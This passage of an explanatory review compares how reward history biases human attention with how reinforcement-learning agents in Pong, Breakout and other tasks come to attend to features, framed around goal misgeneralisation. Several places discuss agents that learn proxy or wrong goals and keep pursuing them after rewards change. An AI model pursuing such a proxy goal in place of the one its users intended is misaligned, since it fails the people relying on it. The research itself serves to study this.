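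Their own experiments used the eye-movement task, in which looking at the coloured circle cancels the reward. Participants won pictures of fruit worth points, and the points were worth money. The circle's colour signalled which fruit was available, for example blue for a lemon and orange for a banana. During 384 training trials, one fruit was worth 500 points and the other 10. The experimenters could then change the value of a fruit without changing which fruit each colour signalled.

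In one experiment, 51 people were told that both fruits were now worth 10 points, and in another, 55 people were told that both were worth 500. Everyone could state the new values correctly, and most knew which colour went with which fruit. But over the next 192 trials, people still looked more often at the colour that had signalled the 500-point fruit. The bias also persisted in the half of each group who continued to see which fruit they had won.

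In a third experiment, with 86 people, the two values swapped for some participants. One group kept the original values, and its bias continued as before. Another group learned of the swap but no longer saw which fruit they won on each trial. These participants stopped showing a reliable preference for the old high-reward colour, but they did not switch to the new one. The data were about ten times more likely if this group had no bias than if its bias had reversed.

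The last group learned of the swap and also saw which fruit they won. Their bias did reverse, and they looked more often at the newly valuable colour. Over all trials, this reversal fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051), but it was clearer in the fastest third of eye movements (p = 0.017). Most of the change happened within the first block of 24 trials.

Le and colleagues suggest that changing an attentional bias takes effort, and that people make the effort only when one reward is better than the other. If both fruits are worth 10 points, a glance at either colour loses the same 10 points, so people gain little by correcting the old preference. When the values swap, the old preference is for the wrong colour. This explanation fits the results, although the experiments did not measure effort or motivation directly.

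Part of the bias therefore depends on what people know about the current reward, and part changes only when they experience the new outcomes. The swap is a close human equivalent of moving an agent's reward and continuing to train it. The old bias did not survive the swap, although it lasted through hundreds of trials when rewards merely stopped or became equal. Persistence in those simpler tests doesn't show that the bias would withstand a new reward that conflicts with it.

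### Do people have to know the rule?

Psychologists often describe value-driven capture as something people learn without realising it. In one of Le Pelley and colleagues' original experiments, participants who seemed unaware of the rule linking distractors to reward still showed capture. But nobody asked them about the rule until they had done 1,728 trials over three days. Garre-Frutos, Lupiáñez and Vadillo (2025) argue in *Value-modulated attentional capture depends on awareness* that some might have worked out the rule early and forgotten it by the end. When people know the rule from the start, capture can appear within 40 trials.

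Earlier work had suggested that instructions mattered. In *Don't let it distract you*, Failing and Theeuwes (2017) ran six experiments in which the reward-signalling colour did not stand out from the others. In the first four, they explained the link between colour and reward, and the colour captured attention each time. In the fifth, they did not explain the link, and the effect disappeared. In the sixth, they used fewer distractor colours, which should have made the link easier to notice, but the colour captured attention only in participants who correctly identified the link.

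In 2025 Garre-Frutos and colleagues tested the role of instructions more directly. First, 82 people did 288 trials of the key-press task knowing that speed earned points but not that colour affected how many. A coloured circle slowed them down, but the high-reward colour slowed them by only 1.4 milliseconds more than the low-reward one, which was not a reliable difference. The researchers then randomly assigned another group of participants, 162 after exclusions, to do the task with or without an explanation of how colour affected points. The difference between the high-reward and low-reward colours was 14.7 milliseconds in those who received the explanation and 3.9 milliseconds in those who did not. The smaller figure was not reliably different from zero, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.010).

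The explanation clearly affected learning, but it's less clear that conscious knowledge was responsible. At the end, participants estimated the share of their points that came from trials with the high-reward colour. The true share was about 90%. Informed participants' estimates averaged 68% and uninformed participants' 56%, where 50% would mean that both colours had earned equal points. Within each group, people who gave higher estimates did not show reliably more capture overall. In a further analysis, capture grew over the session in uninformed people with high estimates, as it might if they had worked out the rule along the way. But these estimates are a rough measure of what someone knew during the task.

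Instructions about colour also give people a reason to attend to colour, and that attention might explain the instructions' effect. The researchers separated the two possibilities in the experiment they published in September 2026. They did not explain the contingency to any of the 153 participants. On 12 to 24 of the 288 trials, a letter R appeared after the points had been shown. One group then had to report the colour of the distractor they had just seen, and the other had to report which side of the display it had been on. Both groups had to attend to the distractor, but only the first had to attend to its colour, which signalled reward.

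The high-reward colour slowed the colour group by 10.4 milliseconds more than the low-reward colour did. In the location group the difference was 1.2 milliseconds, which was not reliable. The groups were about equally accurate on the extra question and did not differ detectably in how much they knew about the contingency. People who knew more showed more capture, but the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for knowledge (7.2 against −0.9 milliseconds).

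This is good evidence that attending to the right feature helps people learn, although the statistical support is modest. The researchers had predicted the direction of the difference and used a one-sided test, which gave p = 0.025 before the adjustment and 0.037 after it. Two-sided tests would give about 0.05 and 0.07. A replication would be especially useful because the experiment offers a simple explanation for an inconsistency in earlier work. In the training-then-test design, people must attend to colour to find their targets, so they may learn its value even if they never notice the rule. When colour appears only on distractors, people have no reason to attend to it unless the instructions or an extra question give them one.

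In one experiment in *Distraction driven by reward history*, 69 people identified a letter surrounded by other letters, whose colour signalled a reward but was irrelevant to the answer. When the colours later appeared on distractors, their value had no overall effect on response times. Previously rewarded colours did capture attention when the preceding display had contained an unrewarded colour. Seeing one rewarded colour seems to have made people better at ignoring the next, which hid the effect in the average. The lack of an overall effect therefore doesn't always mean that people learned nothing.

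### How large and how automatic is the effect?

Meta-analyses combine results from many experiments by putting them on a common scale. For this kind of distraction, a standard measure is

d = (M_high − M_low) / SD_diff

where M_high and M_low are the average response times with the high- and low-reward distractors, and SD_diff is the standard deviation of the difference between them across people. A d of 0.35 means that the average slowing is about a third as large as this spread. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 64% of people would have a slower average with the high-reward distractor, compared with 50% if reward had no effect.

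Rusz, Le Pelley and colleagues, in *Reward-Driven Distraction*, published an estimate of 0.35 in 2020, based on a wide range of tasks. More recent analyses focus on the type of task that Le Pelley and colleagues introduced, and show how much the estimate depends on instructions and attention:

| Analysis | Experiments or groups included | Pooled effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Rusz and colleagues, 2020 | Many kinds of reward-driven distraction | 0.35 (0.26 to 0.48) |
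| Garre-Frutos and colleagues, 2025 | 59 comparisons using the Le Pelley type of task | 0.51 (0.44 to 0.58) |
| The same analysis | Only experiments that did not explain the contingency | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.31) |
| Garre-Frutos and colleagues, 2026 | Their own groups that knew the contingency or reported colour | 0.36 (0.25 to 0.47) |
| The same analysis | Their own groups that did neither | 0.08 (−0.05 to 0.21) |

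The two estimates from the 2026 analysis are 12.4 and 2.2 milliseconds. Both come from the researchers' own similar experiments, so they are easy to compare but may not apply to other tasks.

The estimate of 0.17 is harder to interpret. Its interval excludes zero, which suggests that people can learn a little without an explanation, but in a Bayesian analysis of the same experiments the data were about four times more likely if there was no effect. Some participants probably worked out the contingency, which could produce a small average effect even if nobody learned it unconsciously. Longer training was also associated with larger effects. People may be able to learn the contingency slowly without instructions, in which case 288 trials are too few, or longer training may give more of them time to work it out.

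These findings show that calling the bias "automatic" is misleading unless the word refers to a particular stage. Learning the bias doesn't seem to be fully automatic, because it depends strongly on whether people know about the contingency or attend to the colour. Once people have learned it, capture is automatic in several respects: it appears in very fast eye movements, works against their interests, and continues after they are told that the rewards have stopped. People can still reverse the bias when the rewards swap.

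The effect on performance is small, a difference of 10 to 15 milliseconds on responses that take around 700 milliseconds. Participants answered 95.3% of the displays correctly in the 2026 experiment and about 94% in the 2024 experiment, and accuracy did not differ reliably between the high- and low-reward colours in either. The researchers had excluded people who scored below 70%, but these were only about a dozen of the 193 who finished the 2024 experiment, so the exclusions cannot account for the high average.

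People were clearly still trying to report the line in the diamond. The line inside the coloured circle was tilted at 45 degrees, which matched neither answer, so anyone who mistook the circle for the target would have had to guess. In the eye-movement task, people can lose the whole reward for a trial with a single glance, but that is because the experimenters penalised brief distractions severely. These results support acquisition and some forms of persistence, but not steering, because people kept the right goal.

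Distractors that signal reward can also disrupt harder tasks. In *Reward-associated distractors can harm cognitive performance*, Rusz, Bijleveld and Kompier (2018) had people do mental arithmetic while irrelevant stimuli appeared. Stimuli previously associated with money impaired performance in one experiment, but in a second they did so only when they appeared relatively early in the task.

Camara, Manohar and Husain (2013) found in *Past rewards capture spatial attention and action choices* that a conspicuous distractor drew people's eyes more strongly when it appeared in a previously rewarded location, even when looking there now brought a punishment. When people could choose freely where to direct an action, they also tended to favour previously rewarded locations. The people whose eyes were most easily drawn to these locations were the most likely to choose them.

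This comes closer to steering, because past reward influenced what people chose as well as how quickly they acted. But preferring one location in a free choice isn't the same as abandoning an assigned goal. The correlation also doesn't show that involuntary glances caused the choices, since people more sensitive to reward might show both tendencies.

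## Attention decides which features people learn about

In the visual-search experiments, previously rewarded colours did little harm, partly because the experimenters had told people what to look for. Outside the laboratory, people often have to learn what to look for from the results of their choices, and biased attention can then do more harm. Suppose someone who still notices orange awnings has an excellent lunch at a new stall with an orange awning and a long queue. Either could be a sign of good food. If the person paid most attention to the awning, they may associate the good food mainly with the awning and look for one next time, even though a queue would be a better guide.

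Psychologists studying conditioning have detailed models of how learners divide credit among cues that occur together. These models offer one explanation of how distraction could lead a learner to a wrong goal, and their mathematics is close to that of reinforcement learning.

### How cues compete for credit

In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a cue, such as a tone, signals an important outcome, such as food or an electric shock. Rescorla and Wagner published the most influential model of this process in 1972. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, give its rule as

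ΔV_A = α_A · β · (λ − V_T)

V_A is the associative strength of cue A, or how strongly the animal expects the outcome when A appears, and ΔV_A is the change in that strength on one trial. λ is the strength at which the animal fully expects the outcome. V_T is the total strength of all the cues present, so λ − V_T is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the animal expected. α_A depends on how noticeable the cue is, β depends on the outcome, and their product is the cue's learning rate.

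Earlier models compared the outcome with the strength of each cue separately. In this one, all the cues share a single error, so a cue can gain strength only from the part of the outcome that the other cues don't already predict. The shared error explains blocking, which Kamin demonstrated in 1969. He trained rats to expect a shock after one cue, then added a second cue alongside the first and kept giving the same shock. The rats learned very little about the second cue, although a shock followed it every time. In the model, the first cue's strength had nearly reached λ by the time the second was added, so the error was close to zero and the second cue gained almost no strength.

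Overshadowing needs no earlier training. When two new cues appear together, the less noticeable one often gains less strength than it would have alone. Suppose two cues, with learning rates of 0.4 and 0.1, both start with zero strength and always occur together before a reward of 1.

| Trial | Shared error | First cue's strength afterwards | Second cue's strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
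| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| After many trials | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The first cue gains four times as much strength as the second on every trial, so it ends up four times as strong. The second cue would eventually have reached a strength of 1 if it had been trained alone.

People show overshadowing too. *Attention and associative learning in humans* (Le Pelley, Mitchell and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which Denton and Kruschke taught people which of three responses went with pairs of dot patterns. People who had learned about a faint green pattern alongside an equally faint red one later gave the right response to the green pattern 82% of the time. When the red pattern had been conspicuous, they were right only 38% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

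In the worked example, strengths of 0.5 and 0.5, or 0 and 1, would predict the reward just as well as 0.8 and 0.2. Once the total reaches 1, the error is zero, so more training of the same kind can't change each cue's strength. The sphere-visiting agent's rewards were ambiguous in the same way.

The division of credit starts to matter when the cues appear on different options. A learner that always picks the option with the greater strength will choose the first cue, which is a mistake if only the second now brings the reward. If it keeps learning, it soon corrects the mistake. Each unrewarded choice takes 40% off the first cue's strength, which falls from 0.8 to 0.48, then to 0.29 and 0.17. This is below the second cue's strength, so the learner picks the second cue on its fourth choice. The high learning rate that gave the first cue most of the credit also makes it lose that credit quickly.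 But if the strengths no longer change, as in most tests of goal misgeneralisation, the learner will go on choosing the wrong cue indefinitely.

### How experience changes the learning rates

Rescorla and Wagner tied a cue's learning rate mainly to its physical intensity. For past experience to decide which cue gets the credit in the worked example, it must be able to change that rate. In 1975 Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that it does, and that animals pay more attention to cues that have predicted well. Pearce and Hall (1980), in *A Model for Pavlovian Learning*, write the proposal as two conditions:

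α_A rises if |λ − V_A| < |λ − V_X|

α_A falls if |λ − V_A| ≥ |λ − V_X|

V_X is the combined strength of the other cues present. Attention to a cue therefore rises if the cue predicts the outcome better than the other cues combined, and falls if it does no better.

This explains blocking differently. The animal learns to ignore the added cue because the old one predicts the shock better. It can do so only after meeting the two cues together, so it should learn about the added cue normally on the first trial with both. Mackintosh found that rats trained on the old cue did learn as much about the added cue from that trial as rats with no earlier training, and that they learned no more about it from further trials. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can't easily account for learning on the first trial, because the rats already expected the shock.

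Mackintosh's model also gives each cue its own error, λ − V_A, instead of a shared one. If the learning rates stayed at 0.4 and 0.1, both cues would eventually reach a strength of 1, but the second would take longer. The second cue stays weak only if attention to it falls before it catches up. To explain the final strengths of 0.8 and 0.2 by past experience, we therefore have to combine Rescorla and Wagner's shared error with Mackintosh's idea that learning rates depend on experience. The combination is reasonable because Pearce and Bouton cite evidence for both explanations of blocking and think it probably has more than one cause.

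Pearce and Hall proposed nearly the opposite of Mackintosh's rule. They argued that an animal has nothing more to learn about a cue whose consequences it can already predict, so attention should go to cues that have recently preceded surprises. In their model, a cue's learning rate on one trial depends on the size of the prediction error on the trial before:

α_A(n) = |λ(n−1) − V_T(n−1)|

In an experiment Hall and Pearce published in 1979, rats first learned that a tone signalled a weak shock, and then the shock became stronger. These rats learned about the stronger shock more slowly than rats that had first been trained with a light and had never heard the tone. Mackintosh's rule implies that they should have learned faster, since the tone had been the best predictor available. In a later experiment, Hall and Pearce played the tone twice without a shock before introducing the stronger shock.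 The rats then learned as quickly as those first trained with the light, presumably because the missing shocks were a surprise.

The disagreement matters for the idea that reward history leads to wrong goals. If Mackintosh is right, a cue that reliably came with reward will get credit for later rewards, even if it has nothing to do with them. If Pearce and Hall are right, a cue that has routinely come with reward will get less credit for the next reward, so the effect of past reward will tend to correct itself.

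Pearce and Bouton describe the evidence from animals as contradictory. In a 2016 review, Le Pelley and colleagues found many human experiments that support Mackintosh's principle and relatively few that support Pearce and Hall's. Both principles could still operate in people, and *Uncertainty and Predictiveness Modulate Attention in Human Predictive Learning* discusses hybrid models that include both. Dayan and colleagues suggested in 2000 that someone should attend to the best predictors when choosing and to the most uncertain cues when learning from the result.

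### Apples, bananas and a second patient

Le Pelley and McLaren (2003) ran the human experiment most like the two-cue example. Participants read what a fictitious patient had eaten and predicted which of two allergic reactions would follow. Some foods, such as apples, always came before the same reaction, while others, such as bananas, came before each reaction equally often and so were useless for predicting which would follow.

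Participants then met Mr Y, who ate the same foods but had different reactions. Each of his meals paired a food that had been informative for Mr X with one that had been uninformative. For example, apples, which had been informative, might always appear with bananas, which had not, so that both predicted nausea perfectly. Participants still learned the link with nausea more strongly for apples than for bananas. Other researchers have repeated this result many times. In a 2011 version with eye tracking, participants also kept looking longer at the foods that had been informative for Mr X, although both foods in each meal predicted Mr Y's reactions equally well.

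This is evidence that an attentional bias can outlast the conditions that produced it and affect what people learn next. It's less clear that the bias is involuntary, since someone might reasonably guess that the foods that mattered for one patient would matter for another. Before the second phase, Mitchell and colleagues told some participants that the previously informative foods were unlikely to determine the new outcomes, and Le Pelley and colleagues report that such instructions can alter the effect. People who can reason their way out of a bias have an advantage over an agent that can learn only from its rewards.

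Experience can also bias attention towards a whole category of features, such as colour. In a 1966 experiment by Eimas, children learned to find a winning chip behind one of two coloured shapes. For some, the colour showed where the chip was, and for others, the shape did. Eimas then introduced new colours and shapes, and colour showed where the chip was for every child. Children who had previously relied on colour learned faster, although none of them had seen the new colours before. *A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting* finds that many adults also struggle when the relevant category changes, whereas a model that learns only about individual features makes the same number of errors whether or not it changes.

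None of these results depends on how much reward a cue once brought. Apples attracted attention because they were informative, and Mr X's reactions were not a reward. Evidence about reward comes from the experiments on value-driven capture, in which the high-paying and low-paying colours were equally informative. Le Pelley and colleagues combine the two sets of findings and propose that attention depends on how strongly a cue is associated with significant outcomes. If so, people should later give a colour that once earned them a lot of money too much credit for a new reward. That prediction is plausible, but it relies on separate evidence for each step, that reward changes attention and that attention changes learning.

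The second of these links has good support. Garre-Frutos and colleagues found that people learned a colour's value more readily when they had to report the colour. In *The influence of attention and reward on the learning of stimulus-response associations*, Vartak, Jeurissen and colleagues (2017) gave people redundant cues, any one of which was enough to work out the correct response, and found that people learned only about the cues they had attended to.

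The link from association to attention is less dependable, and knowing that something is a good predictor is apparently not enough to make people look at it. Eatherington and Haselgrove (2022), in *The Role of Prediction in Learned Predictiveness*, showed people a target with two other items, one that always accompanied it and one unrelated to it. People learned both relationships well in all three experiments, but they developed a bias towards looking at the reliable companion only under some conditions.

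### Faces, landmarks and tools

Most of these experiments infer attention from what people learn, which makes it hard to study how attention and learning affect each other. *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments* (Leong, Radulescu and colleagues, 2017) measured attention separately from learning on every trial while 25 people learned by trial and error.

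Each trial offered three options, and each option combined a famous face, a famous landmark and a common tool. Participants had 1.5 seconds to choose one. In each game of 25 trials, only one category mattered. Choosing the option with the target feature in that category, such as a wrench, brought a reward 75% of the time, while choosing any other option brought a reward 25% of the time. The computer shuffled the features into new combinations on every trial. Participants knew when a new game had begun but had to discover which category and which feature mattered. They solved slightly under half of the games by a strict standard, which required choosing the target on all of the last five trials.

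Attention is useful in this task because there are 27 possible combinations of a face, a landmark and a tool, too many to learn about separately in 25 trials. Someone who attends only to tools has three things to learn about, but will learn little of use if the landmarks matter instead.

The researchers measured attention in two ways. An eye tracker recorded how long people looked at each category, and a brain scanner recorded activity in visual areas that respond differently to faces, landmarks and tools. A computer program learned to recognise these patterns in a separate task, where it identified the category a person was attending to 87% of the time (chance was 33%). The two measures correlated only moderately (0.34), so each probably contained information that the other lacked. The researchers combined them into a share of attention for each category, with the three shares adding up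 to one.

They then used these shares in a learning model similar to Rescorla and Wagner's:

V(S) = Σ φ_d · v_d

δ = r − V(S)

v_d ← v_d + η · φ_d · δ

Here v_d is the learned value of an option's feature in category d (its face, for example) and φ_d is the share of attention that category receives. V(S) is the value of the whole option, r is the reward, δ is the prediction error and η is a general learning rate. Attention determines both how much each feature counts towards the choice and how much the feature's value changes after the result.

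The two effects compound. Suppose a person gives faces two-thirds of their attention and tools one-third, and one face and one tool always appear together before a reward of 1. Each feature's contribution to the expected reward, φ_d · v_d, grows in proportion to the square of its attention share, so the face's contribution grows four times as fast as the tool's. The face ends up contributing 0.8 and the tool 0.2, the same division as in the earlier example, although the face received only twice as much attention.

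Leong and colleagues compared this model with three others. In one, attention affected only choice, in another it affected only learning, and in the third every category always counted equally. They fitted each model to all but one of a person's games and tested how well it predicted the choices in the remaining game. The model in which attention affected both choice and learning did best for 21 of the 25 people. Its advantage over the equal-attention model appeared by the second trial of a game. The results also held in games that people failed to solve, so they did not depend on people having already found the right category.

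The same model also fitted brain activity. Its estimates of an option's value correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in judging value, and its prediction errors correlated with activity in the striatum, which receives dopamine signals.

Learning affected attention in turn. On 61% of trials, the category getting the most attention contained the feature with the highest learned value. This rose to 72% when attention was strongly focused. People changed their main focus on about a third of trials, and were more likely to do so after a run of unrewarded choices. Learned value, which also falls when an expected reward fails to arrive, explained people's gaze better than past choices or past rewards did. When attention was measured from brain data alone, learned value was not reliably better than past rewards.

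Together, these results describe a loop in which attention influences which features gain value, and valuable features attract attention. An early preference could therefore reinforce itself. Someone who happens to look at faces when a reward arrives will value faces more, look at them more and credit them with the next reward too.

But the researchers observed attention without controlling it, so the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. Someone who already suspects that tools matter will both look at tools and choose by them. The task also made mistakes easier to correct, because the constant reshuffling separated the target from whatever had appeared beside it. And since people knew when a new game had started, they had good reason to abandon their old preferences. The experiment supports a claim about how people acquire a bias, but it doesn't test whether the bias would persist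 and lead them to pursue the wrong feature in the next game. Results may also differ in animals. *Animal Learning in a Multidimensional Discrimination Task* reports quite different patterns of attention, although it estimated attention from the animals' choices instead of measuring it directly.

### An artificial agent with the same loop

Blakeman and Mareschal (2020), in *Selective Particle Attention*, built an agent in which attention and reward learning affect each other in much the same way. A fixed network, already trained to classify photographs, describes each image by 512 features. An attention system gives each feature a weight, and a second network uses the weighted features to predict reward and choose actions.

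The attention system keeps 250 guesses about which features matter. Some favour the features most active in the current image, the agent's version of physical salience. After each result, the system checks how accurately the second network would have predicted the reward using only the features in each guess. It copies accurate guesses and drops inaccurate ones, then averages the resulting set to get the new attention weights. As in Mackintosh's theory, attention moves towards features that predict reward.

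Attention also affects learning, without any extra learning rule. The second network learns by gradient descent, which changes each connection in proportion to the strength of the signal passing through it. A feature with a low attention weight sends a weak signal, so the network learns little about it. *Attention or memory?* (Bramlage and Cortese, 2020) makes a similar argument about the attention layers in an agent that plays Atari games, but does not measure whether the features with more attention received larger updates.

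In the first test, Blakeman and Mareschal's agent chose among photographs from three categories, such as leopards, faces and soccer balls. Choosing one category earned a reward, and the rewarded category could change without warning every 50 trials. On each of the 20 sets of categories tested, the agent did better than a version that attended to all features equally. It still adapted when the researchers froze the second network and let only attention change, so shifting attention was enough to change its choices.

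The second test was a game in which the agent caught falling shapes, and only one shape earned points. After 1,000 episodes, the researchers changed which shape earned points. The agent's score fell sharply, but the agent recovered faster than a version that attended to a fixed random set of features. The version that attended to everything never learned the game.

The agent therefore reproduces both halves of the loop that Leong and colleagues found in people, along with people's ability to redirect attention when rewards change. It is unknown whether it also reproduces their mistakes. Blakeman and Mareschal did not test it for blocking or overshadowing, or fit it to human choices. Nor did they train it with two features that predicted reward equally well and then separate them, which would directly test steering. One result hints at a lasting bias. The agent's attention weights differed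 between periods in which the same category earned the reward, and the researchers suggest that the previously rewarded category may have been partly responsible. For example, if soccer balls had just earned the reward, the agent might look for round features when it started learning about faces. The first few images in each period could explain the difference equally well.

Even a network with no attention system has something like a separate learning rate for each feature. The simplest kind of network multiplies each input x by a weight w and adds up the results to predict the reward. Gradient descent changes w in proportion to x, so the feature's contribution, w · x, changes in proportion to x². If two features always appear together, one with an input of 2 and the other with an input of 1, the network learns four times as fast about the first as about the second. It ends up giving them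 0.8 and 0.2 of the credit, as if experience had taught it to attend to the first. Brown and Young's latent policy gradients, a model of how trained agents come to value features, also relies on some features being quicker to learn than others.

Feature strength can therefore make agents divide credit as unevenly as reward history can. To separate the two effects, researchers could start with identical agents and reward half for using one feature and half for using the other. They could then train all the agents on tasks in which both features predict reward equally well, and see whether the two groups divide credit differently.

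## Reward changes what Pong and driving agents attend to

Researchers can isolate the effect of reward by training identical networks on tasks that look the same but have different rewards. Beylier and colleagues did this with three versions of the video game Pong. Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with three simulated self-driving cars in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*. In both studies, agents rewarded for different things attended to different things. Only the Pong study provides evidence that these differences in attention affected what the agents did.

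### How researchers measure an agent's attention

A Pong agent has no eyes to track, so researchers have to work out from the network itself which parts of the screen matter. One way is to blur a small patch of the picture and see how much the network's activity changes:

S(p) = ½ ‖F(x) − F(x_p)‖²

Here x is the original picture, x_p is the same picture with a blur centred on pixel p, and F is the network's internal activity just before it chooses an action. The double bars stand for the distance between the two patterns of activity. If S(p) is large, losing the detail around p changes the network's activity a lot. Repeating the calculation across the screen produces a saliency map.

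Blurring is slow because the network has to process the picture again for every patch. Gradient methods instead calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. It divides each unit's score among the units that fed into it, roughly in proportion to their contributions, until the whole score has been distributed among the pixels. Beylier and colleagues relied mainly on LRP because its maps are sharper, with less of the score scattered over the background.

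Maps of single frames are hard to compare, so Beylier and colleagues added up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, such as a ball or a paddle, and averaged the totals over many pictures. In the form that works with any saliency method, the calculation is

h(o) = (1/N) Σ_x Σ_(p in o) S(p)

where o is the object and N is the number of pictures. They used the same 50 inputs throughout training, each consisting of four successive frames. If an object's share rises during training, the cause must therefore be a change in the network, since the pictures are the same.

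### Agents' attention becomes more like human gaze

In an earlier study, *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents on six Atari games and used blurring to make saliency maps. They compared these maps with the predictions of a model trained on expert players' eye movements. The average correlation was 0.170 before training and 0.320 after, and it tended to rise with the agents' scores. During training, the maps became less like those of a standard model of physical salience, which highlights conspicuous colours, edges and brightness.

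Guo and colleagues attributed this change to reward, but a before-and-after comparison can't isolate reward's effect, because training also changes how well an agent plays and what it experiences. They came closer to isolating it by varying the discount factor γ, which controls how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, so a reward 50 steps away keeps 0.5% of its value at γ = 0.9 and 99.5% at γ = 0.9999.

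In one example from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, the map for agents trained with γ = 0.9 highlighted mainly the ball. With γ = 0.9999, it highlighted the number of lives left, which affects reward only much later. The game and its points were the same, so the weight the agents gave future reward apparently affected what they attended to. However, the agents with γ = 0.9999 also played badly, so some of the difference may come from their failure to learn.

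An agent can attend to the same things as a person and still make a bad decision. Just before agents lost a life in Ms. Pac-Man, their maps resembled human gaze more than usual. In one example, the agent attended to an approaching ghost and then ran into it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the resemblance was weaker than usual before a death, and in the example, an agent didn't attend to an enemy that the gaze model highlighted. An agent can therefore fail because it attends to the wrong object or because it responds badly to the right one. Only the first kind of failure would fit the hypothesis that biased attention causes agents' mistakes.

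### Three versions of Pong

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. Beylier and colleagues built three versions, two of which have an extra ball:

| Version | Reward for the original ball | Reward for the extra ball |
|---|---|---|
| One ball | +1 for scoring, −1 for missing | No extra ball |
| Distractor | The same | None |
| Two paying balls | The same | +1 for each hit, −1 for each miss |

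They trained 50 agents on each version with A2C, an algorithm related to PPO. In all three versions, the agents' maps highlighted objects in a similar order: first the displayed scores, then the balls, then the opponent's paddle and finally the agent's own paddle. The last change came at about the time the agents started to play better.

By the end of training, the distractor agents' maps gave more weight to the original ball, while the maps of agents rewarded for both balls gave more weight to the extra one. Beylier and colleagues tested this difference with a statistic that compares variation between groups with variation within them. The result was 0.97, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation).

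The preference for the extra ball makes sense because every hit on it earned a point immediately, whereas returning the original ball earned a point only if the opponent then missed it. Frequent reward may have had the same effect here that Langosco and colleagues expect it to have on proxy goals.

To test whether the saliency maps were related to behaviour, Beylier and colleagues gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball with the larger share of their saliency map. This is better evidence of a link between attention and choice than most saliency studies offer, but it is a correlation, so training could have changed the maps and the choices separately.

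The balls also differed in colour, one white and the other yellow. The agents saw the game in greyscale, where the standard conversion gives these colours brightnesses of 236 and about 226 out of 255. To check that this small difference didn't matter, the researchers trained another 20 agents per version with the colours swapped. The new agents' maps favoured the same ball as before, so the preference depended on the ball's role in the game. Swapping the colours after training would be a different test, showing whether an agent had learned to follow a particular brightness.

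The extra ball's movement also differed between the games, and this difference is harder to dismiss. The ball bounced off both paddles in the distractor version but passed through the opponent's paddle in the version where both balls earned rewards. Beylier and colleagues found that changing how fast objects move can alter what an agent attends to. Reward is still the more likely explanation, because the agents' preferences match the reward for each ball. Training agents with identical bounces and different rewards would show whether reward is responsible.

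### The ball that never paid

The extra ball in the distractor version gave no reward, but it still took up a noticeable share of the agents' saliency maps at the end of training. The agents also sometimes chose it over the original ball in the two-ball test. Beylier and colleagues describe this as attention to an irrelevant cue.

This resembles value-driven capture, in which people are distracted by colours that used to signal money. Other explanations are more plausible, though, because hitting or missing this ball had never affected the agents' reward.

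The simplest explanation is that the balls looked almost the same. An agent that learns to react to a small, bright, moving square will react to both balls until it learns to tell them apart. The maps fit this explanation, since they showed little difference between the balls at first and more as training went on. If this is right, the original ball's reward indirectly led the agents to attend to the extra ball, because what they learned about one carried over to the other.

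The extra ball was probably also useful. Both balls started in the middle of the screen and moved towards the same side at the same speed, but one went up and the other down, so their paths were mirror images until one met a paddle that the other missed. Until then, an agent could work out where the original ball was from the position of the extra one. Even after that, an agent might need to track the extra ball to avoid confusing the two.

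The measurement method may also explain some of the effect. Saliency methods also respond to size and edges, so they would probably give a ball some weight whatever the agent had learned.

These explanations make different predictions. If likeness is the cause, making the extra ball a different shape should reduce its share of attention. If its position is useful, starting it at a random place should reduce that share. Deleting it from the screen would also test whether its position is useful, because agents that relied on it to locate the original ball should then play worse. The two-ball test is more interesting than the saliency maps in one respect, because an agent that goes for the wrong ball misses the one that matters. But an agent that mistakes one ball for the other may still have the right goal.

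### Agents that relied on the bricks

Beylier and colleagues' Breakout experiment provides stronger evidence that saliency maps can identify features an agent uses. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly, whereas DQN and its variant QR-DQN learn to predict how much reward each action will lead to. By the end of training, bricks received about 60% of the saliency assigned to objects in the DQN and QR-DQN agents, compared with about 20% in the A2C and PPO agents.

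The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. They measured the effect as

Δr = (r_changed − r_original) / r_original

where r is the average score over ten games. A value of 0 means that the score stayed the same, and −1 means that the agent scored nothing. The DQN and QR-DQN agents approached −1 at points during training, while A2C and PPO agents stayed close to 0. Altering a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The DQN agents therefore failed because of what had changed, and the maps had correctly identified it.

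All four algorithms received the same reward, though, so reward can't explain why they relied on different features. Part of the explanation is that DQN and QR-DQN store past experiences in a replay buffer and learn from each one many times. Beylier and colleagues varied the buffer's size from 100 to 1,000,000 experiences. In DQN agents, larger buffers raised the bricks' share from about 25% to about 60%, and the agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. However, there were only three agents per setting, and the effect was weaker in QR-DQN.

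In another of their experiments, an agent had to press one of four coloured buttons with a simulated, muscled arm. The buttons never moved in training, so the agent could find them equally well by sight or by sensing the position of its arm, and it relied more on arm position. Agents trained with buttons that shifted by up to 10 centimetres paid significantly more attention to the sight of the buttons, although a repeat with a gradient method was inconclusive. Reward alone had not determined which cue the agent would depend on, as with cues that always appear together in conditioning experiments.

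### The case against saliency maps

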